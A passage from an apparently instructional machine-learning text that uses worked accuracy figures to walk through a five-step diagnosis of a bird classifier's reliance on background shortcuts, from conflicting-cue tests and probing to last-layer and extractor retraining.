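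| 3 | The same, 1,600 balanced images | 74% |
| 3 | The same, 3,200 balanced images | 74% |
| 4 | Worst-group accuracy of a network trained with random backgrounds, after the same refitting | 91% |

The first step is to test the network with conflicting cues. Accuracy falls by 57 points when the background is misleading, so the network probably relies on the background. If accuracy had barely changed, this background correlation would not be the problem. Randomizing one cue at a time, as Shah and colleagues did, gives the same kind of evidence.

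**Step 2 is to decode the core feature and compare the result with baselines.** The probe reaches 79% on the fine-tuned network, well above the 56% for random weights, so the representation contains usable information about the bird. But the probe reaches 85% on the pretrained network, so fine-tuning made the bird harder to decode. Without the pretrained baseline, a reader could wrongly conclude that the network learned this information from the bird photographs.

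**Step 3: retrain the output layer on balanced data.** Worst-group accuracy rises from 40% to 74%, so better output weights repair a large part of the failure. Doubling the balanced set from 1,600 to 3,200 images adds nothing, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the remaining errors. The pooling step is also worth retraining, as Chew and Wang do, because it may have mixed the bird with its background. Suppose this raises the score only to 75%.

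**The fourth step is to compare the original network with one trained on the core feature alone.** The comparison network needs the same architecture, starting weights and number of training images, but its images should have random backgrounds. With no backgrounds at all, it would find ordinary scenes unfamiliar. The comparison network scores 91%, so the task is learnable. The original network scores 40%, and refitting its output layer closes all but about 17 points of that 51-point gap. If the comparison network had scored 76%, the remaining errors would mostly reflect difficult photographs or too little data, and training a new extractor on the same images would be unlikely to help much.

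**Step 5: retrain the extractor.** Fine-tuning lowered the probe's accuracy from 85% to 79%, so the first methods to try are those that protect pretrained features, such as Freeze then Train or fitting the output layer before fine-tuning. If the pretrained network had scored only 60%, there would have been little to protect, and changing the data or forcing the network to learn a second feature would make more sense. The new extractor should get the same balanced output layer as in step 3, and its representation is better only if it then scores above 74%.

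Step 4 is often the hardest. Anyone who can randomize the backgrounds of the whole training set could just use the network trained on those images. In practice, the comparison may have to use a smaller set of images, with the ERM network retrained on a set of the same size so that the two are comparable.

The whole procedure requires knowing the shortcut. Otherwise, a practitioner can't construct the conflicting images for step 1, the balanced images for steps 2 and 3, or the uncorrelated training set for step 4. Balancing one cue also leaves others in place. If the waterbird photographs came from an agency that prints a small logo in the corner, a classifier could pass every test in the table by detecting the logo, provided the balanced images have it too.

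People can find possible shortcuts by inspecting the images on which models trained to disagree make different predictions. But these differences don't show which cue defines the label. Determining that requires knowledge of the task or labelled examples from conditions in which the cues don't always occur together.
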